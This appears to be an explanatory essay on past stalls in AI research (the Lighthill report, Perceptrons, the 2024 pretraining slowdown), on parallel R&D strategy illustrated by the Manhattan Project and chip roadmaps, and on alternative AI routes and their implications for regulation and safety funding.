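In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to survey AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to support. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

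He approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he dismissed the research that was supposed to connect them, particularly work on robots. One of his technical objections was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program has ten options at each step of a problem. Looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further.

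Historians often treat the report as a major cause of the later slowdown in British AI research. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traced the decision through archived letters and drafts, which can show what people knew at the time, the order in which they acted, and the reasons they gave in private. Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill before he wrote his apparently independent report. He also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so Lighthill may have been inclined to doubt AI before he began reading about it. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have worried about costs.

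The council's influence does not make the criticism wrong, and other experts disagreed about whether it was right. The council published the survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (1973). The computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill, while Donald Michie, who led much of the AI work at Edinburgh, did not. Lighthill greatly admired Terry Winograd's recent program SHRDLU, but did not think one success changed his overall assessment.

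The archives also contain evidence of a more local cause. Agar cites an account of how colleagues with heavier teaching duties resented Edinburgh's AI researchers. In 1982, Lighthill wrote that difficulties at Edinburgh had driven away two leading scientists, and that his report had helped AI there to flourish. A review that year recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which makes his second claim harder to accept.

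The Defense Department's research agency, the main American funder of AI, also became less willing to pay for open-ended AI research in the 1970s. American researchers faced the same combinatorial explosion, so British AI would probably have had a difficult decade even without Lighthill. The letters can show how the council reached its decision, but not what British researchers would have achieved with more money.

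### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

A perceptron is a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot perform certain tasks. One such task, which later became famous, is "exclusive or", where the network must output yes if exactly one of two inputs is on.

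Let the weights be a and b and the threshold t. The network has to output no when both inputs are off, so t cannot be below zero. It has to output yes for each input alone, so a and b must both be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

A network with an extra layer can do the task easily. But in 1969 researchers had no widely known method for training such networks, and Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers to perceptrons would be fruitless. Neural networks then lost most of their support for almost two decades. Papert later described the usual account, in which the book destroyed the field, as a "romantic story" in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*.

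The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) explains that once one side has won a scientific controversy, the losers find it increasingly hard to show that their position was ever reasonable. Students learn the winning view as fact, and the uncertainty disappears from the textbooks.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines the claim that researchers had to abandon neural networks. He argues that it became the official history because it helped to legitimise symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit rules. He notes that people rewrote this history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

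This is a good reason to distrust a verdict of "technical limit" when it comes from people competing for the same money. But the limit was more than a matter of opinion. The proof about "exclusive or" is correct, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had also struggled to train networks with several adjustable layers and had turned largely to signal processing before the book came out. People could still disagree about whether the same pessimism should apply to every kind of neural network.

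In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) proposes that progress on neural networks stalled because a necessary complement, suitable hardware, was missing. In a hardware lottery, an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the methods behind modern neural networks existed by 1989, but the field did not widely accept them until the 2010s. Training these networks requires a huge number of simple calculations that a computer can do in parallel. Ordinary processors were bad at this, but graphics chips, developed largely for video games, turned out to be very good at it.

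In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software mattered as well as hardware, Hooker explains, because the programming languages that AI students learned until the 1990s suited symbolic AI much better than neural networks.

This fits the pattern in the table, where an old method starts to work once the missing complement arrives. But besides graphics chips, researchers by then also had much larger collections of labelled images and improved methods. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

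A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* doubts that a more generous funder could have brought neural networks forward by 20 years, because the parallel machines would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. If the price of computing halved every two years, a calculation that cost $1,000 in 2010 would have cost about $1 billion in 1970. But money could have paid for theory. According to Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation, now the standard way to train networks with many layers, in 1963 and then reinvented it twice. If more people had been working on neural networks, the method might have spread sooner.

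### The reported slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, thought the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

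The comparison with GPT-3 is fair only if it accounts for differences in inputs such as training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that when a small model's training compute grows by a factor of k, the part of its prediction error that training can remove falls to about k^(−0.093) times its previous size. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly 70 times GPT-3's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, but we can suppose it was ten times GPT-4's.

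| Step | Increase in compute | Expected fall in removable error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70 times | 33% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 times | 19% |

On these figures, GPT-4.5 should have brought a smaller improvement even if pretraining worked as well as before. The percentages are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from very small models. The model described in the reports may also have fallen short of the trend, but we can't tell from press accounts alone.

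A real shortfall could have several causes. Developers may have been running out of good public text, users and benchmarks may have been poor at detecting the improvements, or companies may have found a better use for their money.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train the model to work through a problem before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost substantially more to run. Suppose $100 million spent on pretraining raises a test score by two points, while the same amount spent on reasoning raises it by ten. A company would move its money to reasoning even if pretraining still worked as well as ever.

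Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) still listed as an open question whether returns from pretraining were "really mostly dead". Evidence since then shows much more clearly that AI as a whole kept improving. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. A planner who took the 2024 reports to mean that AI progress had stalled would have been wrong.

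It is harder to tell whether pretraining itself stalled. In Patel and Han's experiment, public text collections and model designs kept improving until 2025, but the models were tiny compared with GPT-4. The evidence seems to fit normal diminishing returns and a shift of attention better than a hard technical limit. A company could test this by pretraining two models with very different amounts of compute, giving both the same reasoning training, and comparing the results. The leading companies probably have such results but have little reason to publish them.

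Secrecy also makes earlier expectations hard to check. In his 2023 essay *Will scaling work*, Patel reported that almost all the researchers he spoke to at large AI companies were confident they could get "self-play" to work, meaning that models would learn from their own attempts, but said they could not give specifics. This looks like a good forecast given the success of reasoning models, but nobody can tell how good because it came without a date or a measure.

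### What hindsight and secrecy hide

The three historical cases are famous partly because each centres on a dramatic document. Fields that faded without one get less attention, so the sample probably exaggerates the influence of reports and books. Three cases are also far too few to estimate how common each cause of stalls is.

Hindsight also distorts explanations of why progress stalled. Because neural networks later succeeded, the decision to abandon them now looks like a blunder. An investigator in 1980 might have used the same evidence to praise the funders for stopping in time. Investigators can reduce this bias by judging a decision only by documents from before it was made, and by studying both methods that recovered and methods that never did.

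Funding's role in a stall is particularly difficult to judge because cuts can both follow a stall and cause one. Suppose a method reaches a technical limit, and its yearly progress falls from 10 to 5. The funder halves the budget in response, and progress falls to 2. A chart that shows only the total decline would make the cut look responsible for all eight points, but the cut explains at most the last three.

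Funding cuts are more informative when they are unrelated to the quality of the work. When FTX collapsed, for example, some AI safety researchers lost grants they had expected. Comparing them with similar researchers who had other funders could show how losing the money affected their research. This comparison would still need care, since some of the affected groups found replacement grants.

### What a funder should record now

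A funder can make a future stall much easier to explain by keeping a few records while the work is going well.

| Record | Question it could help to answer later |
|---|---|
| A dated forecast of results, with the budget it assumes | Did progress fall short at all? |
| Money, staff, computing and data that researchers actually received | Did they get what the forecast assumed? |
| Yearly results from private tests, with a fixed older system for comparison | Did progress slow, or did the test stop detecting it? |
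| Results at several scales, including failures | Did the method reach a limit, or did it need more computing? |
| Reasons for each funding decision, including objections | Did the funder act on results, cost or fashion? |

The forecast should give a range, such as a 20% to 50% fall in errors. A funder who expects that range won't be surprised by a 29% fall, which would look like a failure against a single target of 50%.

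Sarma and colleagues recommend frequently adding new questions and using test sets that developers cannot see, because leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. When a funder changes a test, it should run the old and new versions together for a while. Otherwise, it may not know whether a sudden change in the results came from the models or the test.

The most useful records about leading models belong to the companies that build them. Sarma and colleagues want these companies to monitor how much AI speeds up their own research and record the results in standard formats that they could share if necessary. They recognise that a company may be reluctant to do this alone, since the figures could help competitors or attract regulators' attention.

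As a compromise, a funder or government that gives a company money or access to computing could ask it to deposit its training budgets, test results and ablations with an independent archive, which would keep them private for, say, five years. If progress seemed to stall sooner, a few approved investigators could examine the records and publish only their conclusion about the cause. The company would have to make each deposit soon after the training run, before anyone knew which results would prove embarrassing.

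## Finding and funding alternative routes

If the leading approach to AI reaches a limit, further progress will depend on whether somebody has kept working on another. Funders have to choose which alternatives to support before anyone knows which will work.

Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, studied this problem for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He argued that it may be most efficient to run several projects at once while the work is cheap, then drop the weaker ones as results come in. The case is clearest when the Air Force wants a large advance, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

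Nelson published a worked example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

If the Air Force builds two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6², or 36%, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is

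2 × 10 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88

The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the Air Force has to wait.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |

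The second prototype more than pays for itself, even if delay costs nothing. The third is worth building only because it saves time.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building one prototype and starting a second only if the first is poor. Trying up to three designs this way costs $80 million on average but takes 66 months. On these figures, it is better than building two or three at once only if each month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

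A funder can also combine the two methods, running several projects in parallel in each of a sequence of rounds. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest plan over six periods starts with six projects and increases the number each time, reaching 17 in the last period. An early success saves the cost of the later, larger rounds. Working in sequence is also better if later teams can learn from earlier projects, and working in parallel is better if teams can learn from each other as they go.

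### Routes that fail together

Suppose a funder supports three routes to a goal, each with a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Now suppose that half the time, a shared cause defeats all three. For example, they might all need a type of chip that nobody can make cheaply enough. If each route still has a 30% chance overall, it must have a 60% chance when the shared cause is absent. The chance that at least one works is then

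0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47%

Adding a fourth route with the same weakness raises the chance that at least one works only to 49%, and no number of such routes can raise it above 50%. Adding one that doesn't depend on the chip and has a 30% chance of working raises it to 63%. A funder should therefore ask what each new project has in common with the existing ones, and may do better to choose an unusual project over a slightly more promising one that could fail for the same reason as the rest.

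### Enriching uranium

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of parallel research. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for a uranium bomb, and it is hard to separate because its atoms are only about 1% lighter than the others. In May 1942, the project had five possible ways to produce bomb material, including reactors that would make plutonium instead. Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

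Many scientists had thought the best hope was the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, an experimental machine achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted. A small plant that was supposed to need 6,000 centrifuges might have needed 25,000. The project's leaders scaled down the work in November 1942 and ended it in January 1944.

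By spring 1944, the two remaining uranium separation methods were both in trouble. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested adding a third, thermal diffusion. The project had rejected it early on, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the Navy. Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but it could give the other plants partly enriched uranium to start with. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, gaseous diffusion then raised it to as much as 23%, and electromagnetic separation to as much as 90%.

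Lenfle argues that theories of parallel research leave out this possibility because they treat the projects as competitors and address only which one to select. A funder who closes a project should therefore keep its records and, if possible, a few people who understand it. The centrifuge is another reason to do this, since engineers in the Soviet Union overcame many of its mechanical problems after the war, and centrifuges now produce nearly all the world's enriched uranium.

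A small backup team also rescued the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos had concentrated on a "gun" that fired one piece of plutonium into another, while a few people worked on implosion, which uses explosives to compress a single core. In 1944, tests on reactor-made plutonium showed that it would start reacting too early for the gun to work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The switch would have been much harder if nobody had already been working on implosion.

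The Manhattan Project is an extreme example, and people remember it partly because it succeeded. Its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they cared more about time than money and started building factories before the research was finished. Nelson advised keeping several routes open while they were cheap, so for most funders the small implosion team is a better model than the factories.

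### Chip roadmaps and the "Red Brick Wall"

The semiconductor industry had more time to plan for the limits of its main technology. Chip makers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called lithography, and shorter wavelengths let them print smaller features. From 1992, the American industry published roadmaps of what it would need over the next 15 years, and other countries joined later in the decade.

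ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) warned readers not to assume that every number in the roadmap's tables would come true. A red cell in these tables meant that nobody knew how to manufacture what the industry would need, and people called these cells the "Red Brick Wall". The summary also called for identifying possible replacements for the standard chip technology early and testing their feasibility.

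ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001), the roadmap's chapter on printing circuits, predicted that conventional optical methods would be inadequate for chips due in 2010. It listed several possible successors but said the industry could not afford to develop all the equipment and materials for each one. Its chart therefore marked when to narrow the options for each generation of chips.

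| Route | On the 2001 chart? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Light with a 157-nanometre wavelength | Yes | The industry abandoned it in the 2000s |
| Electron projection | Yes | It never reached mass production |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | Yes | Chip makers were using it in mass production by 2020 |
| 193-nanometre light through water | No | It was on the roadmap by 2003 and became a standard method |

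Levinson (2002), in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, wrote that the industry would need a new technology unless some invention significantly changed optical lithography. That invention was immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the silicon. Microscope users had been doing something similar with oil since the 19th century. Light has a shorter wavelength in water, so 193-nanometre light behaves as if its wavelength were about 134 nanometres, shorter than the 157-nanometre wavelength the industry had been struggling to use. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (ITRS, 2003) included immersion as a candidate.

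Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took much longer than people expected. A chart from NISTEP, a Japanese science policy institute, gave 2008 as its introduction date. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020) reports that it was "finally" in high-volume production after almost two decades on the roadmaps.

The roadmaps were therefore much better at identifying the obstacle than at predicting which route would get past it, or when. A funder can allow for this by reserving some money for ideas that are not on anyone's list. AI funders also have a harder job than chip makers did, because they have no target like feature size that everyone accepts and can measure.

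### How to look for other routes

Researchers can begin looking for alternatives by examining the assumptions behind the leading approach. For each assumption, they ask how it could fail, whether older work avoids the problem, and what inexpensive experiment would show whether that work deserves more money. The table gives three examples for today's language models.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Older work to revisit | A cheap test |
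|---|---|---|---|
| Text and checkable problems teach a model enough about the world | Skills do not carry over to physical or unfamiliar situations | Models that learn to predict their surroundings | Give a robot a few hours of practice, then move it to a new room |
| A model can stop learning once training ends | It cannot master a job that takes months to learn | Research since the 1980s on why neural networks forget | Teach a model 20 invented procedures in turn, then test it on the first |
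| A network can learn to reason reliably from examples | Small errors build up over many steps | Programs that follow explicit logical rules | Compare long proofs by the same model with and without a rule-based checker |

Each test needs a comparison with the leading approach. In the second test, for example, researchers should include an ordinary model that keeps written notes. If that model performs just as well, the new method may be unnecessary.

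Searchers should also ask why people gave up on older work. If they stopped because the work needed something that did not exist yet, as neural networks needed faster computers, that reason may no longer apply.

Cheap tests can make very unlikely routes worth trying. Suppose a route has a 5% chance of working, would cost €100 million to develop, and would be worth €1 billion if it worked. Funding it outright loses €50 million on average. Now suppose a €2 million test passes 80% of the routes that would work and 10% of those that would not. The route then has a 13.5% chance of passing, and the expected gain in millions of euros is

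0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.135 × 100 − 2 = 24.5

Small experiments rule out most bad routes before they become expensive. But they can mislead, as the transformer's modest advantage at small scale showed, so researchers should test a promising route at two or three sizes before rejecting it.

### The main candidates in 2026

World models learn to predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Their best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop them. He thinks predicting text cannot give a system enough understanding of the physical world. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs and Google DeepMind are also working on world models, though DeepMind develops language models as well.

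Some of the best evidence for LeCun's approach comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had not seen, and Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65 to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the model is still far from being able to do most people's jobs.

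Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its developer releases it. Today's language models can use notes and long conversations, but their weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains them again. If developers simply keep updating the weights, the model may lose older skills. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that future systems should learn mainly from their own experience. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this idea.

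It is easier to show that models need continual learning than to show that a method provides it. In November 2025, Google researchers published a design called Hope that updates different parts of a model at different speeds. It did better than comparable transformers on several language tests, but the models had at most about 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long advocated them, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry provided strong evidence for them in January 2024. Its rule-based part solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems alone, and 25 when a language model suggested extra lines and points.

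This advantage had ended by July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that general reasoning models had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad while writing their proofs in ordinary language. Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI can reply that the leading approach has partly adopted theirs, because many leading models now write and run code, which also combines a neural network with exact rules.

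### Will current methods be enough?

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but the field has changed quickly since then. When the survey came out, METR put the 50% time horizon of the best model it had tested at about an hour. By June 2026, even its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 11 hours. The same people would have to be surveyed again before the 76% figure could be used as a current probability.

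It is also unclear what the respondents would count as a current approach. Someone in 2023 might have called reasoning models an alternative route. Developers who expect scaling to suffice can therefore accept that today's models lack something important and expect to add it to those models, perhaps with help from AI systems that do research.

Another argument for scaling is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that general methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. This pattern counts against some neuro-symbolic systems, but less against world models or continual learning, which can also use more computing power. Sutton now doubts that language models are the right route.

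The main weakness in the case for scaling is that success on tasks with checkable answers may not extend to fields such as management. But the alternatives have not shown they can do such work either, and language models are far ahead of them on most office work. Planners should therefore take continued progress from current methods seriously and still give some probability to a stall that only a new route would end.

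### What a new route would do to rules and safety work

Models developed through a new route could fall below the compute thresholds in AI rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. If a new route needed only a hundredth as much compute to reach the same ability, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

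The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, but somebody would first have to notice the model and test it. A government could make this more likely by requiring developers to report unusually capable models regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

Continual learning would cause a different problem, because a model could change after an agency had tested it for release. It might acquire a dangerous skill from its users a month later, and different copies could learn different things. Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when training ends, so it would need a new starting point if training never ended. Regulators would have to repeat their tests while people were using the model, and developers would need a way to undo what it had learned.

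Safety methods may not transfer either. In a Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill suggest that current AI might be unusually safe because it learns from human text, which gives it a deep understanding of human values. They think it would be much harder to instil human goals in a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. Many current models also write out their reasoning in words, which developers can check for warning signs. A world model that plans with abstract numerical representations might not produce any reasoning that developers could read.

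A new route could also be safer. Explicit rules may be easier to inspect than a neural network's weights, and LeCun argues that developers could build safety constraints into systems that plan with world models. These possibilities are reasons to test the safety of each design, since people can infer very little about a system's goals from a label such as "world model".

The calculation for routes that fail together also applies to safety research. If models stop reasoning in words, three methods that depend on readable reasoning will all fail. A safety funder should therefore support some work that does not depend on how today's models are built. This matters most for people preparing for transformative AI to arrive late, because Taylor and MacAskill think an early arrival is especially likely to come from current methods.

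### Should public money speed up the alternatives?

Supporters of public funding argue that companies concentrate on what they can sell soon, so they may neglect a route that needs ten years of basic research. If every leading company uses the same approach, a single technical limit could stop them all. Public researchers could also find out how a new route works before a company deploys it, which would give regulators more warning. Some alternatives may need less computing power, so universities could work on them without a company's budget.

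Opponents reply that investors already support many of these ideas. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, more than most public research programmes could offer. Governments may also choose the wrong projects, or spread their money over so many that none gets far enough to be informative.

The more serious objection is that a successful programme could make transformative AI arrive sooner. The unemployment scheme, for example, would be ready in 2033. On the invented wide forecast, the chance that mass automation has begun rises from 25% by 2033 to 37% by 2037, about three percentage points a year. If public research brought every arrival date forward by a year, the chance that the scheme would be late would rise from 25% to about 28%. On the narrow forecast, it would more than double, from 3% to about 7%.

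Nelson's example does not settle this dispute, because in it the Air Force wants its aircraft as soon as possible. If a month's delay in transformative AI gives society useful time to prepare, the time that parallel research saves is a drawback. People who expect AI to cure diseases sooner will value delay much less than people who fear losing control of AI, and may think that delay does more harm than good.

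Both groups have reason to support parallel work on safety, where faster progress is useful on almost any timeline. They could also agree on cheap tests of neglected routes, provided that researchers examine safety as well as ability. These tests might speed up AI if they revealed a promising method, so a funder should decide who will see the results before the tests begin. Paying to scale up a successful route is much harder to justify while companies are willing to do it, and a government should first work out which of its own preparations would not be ready in time if it did so.
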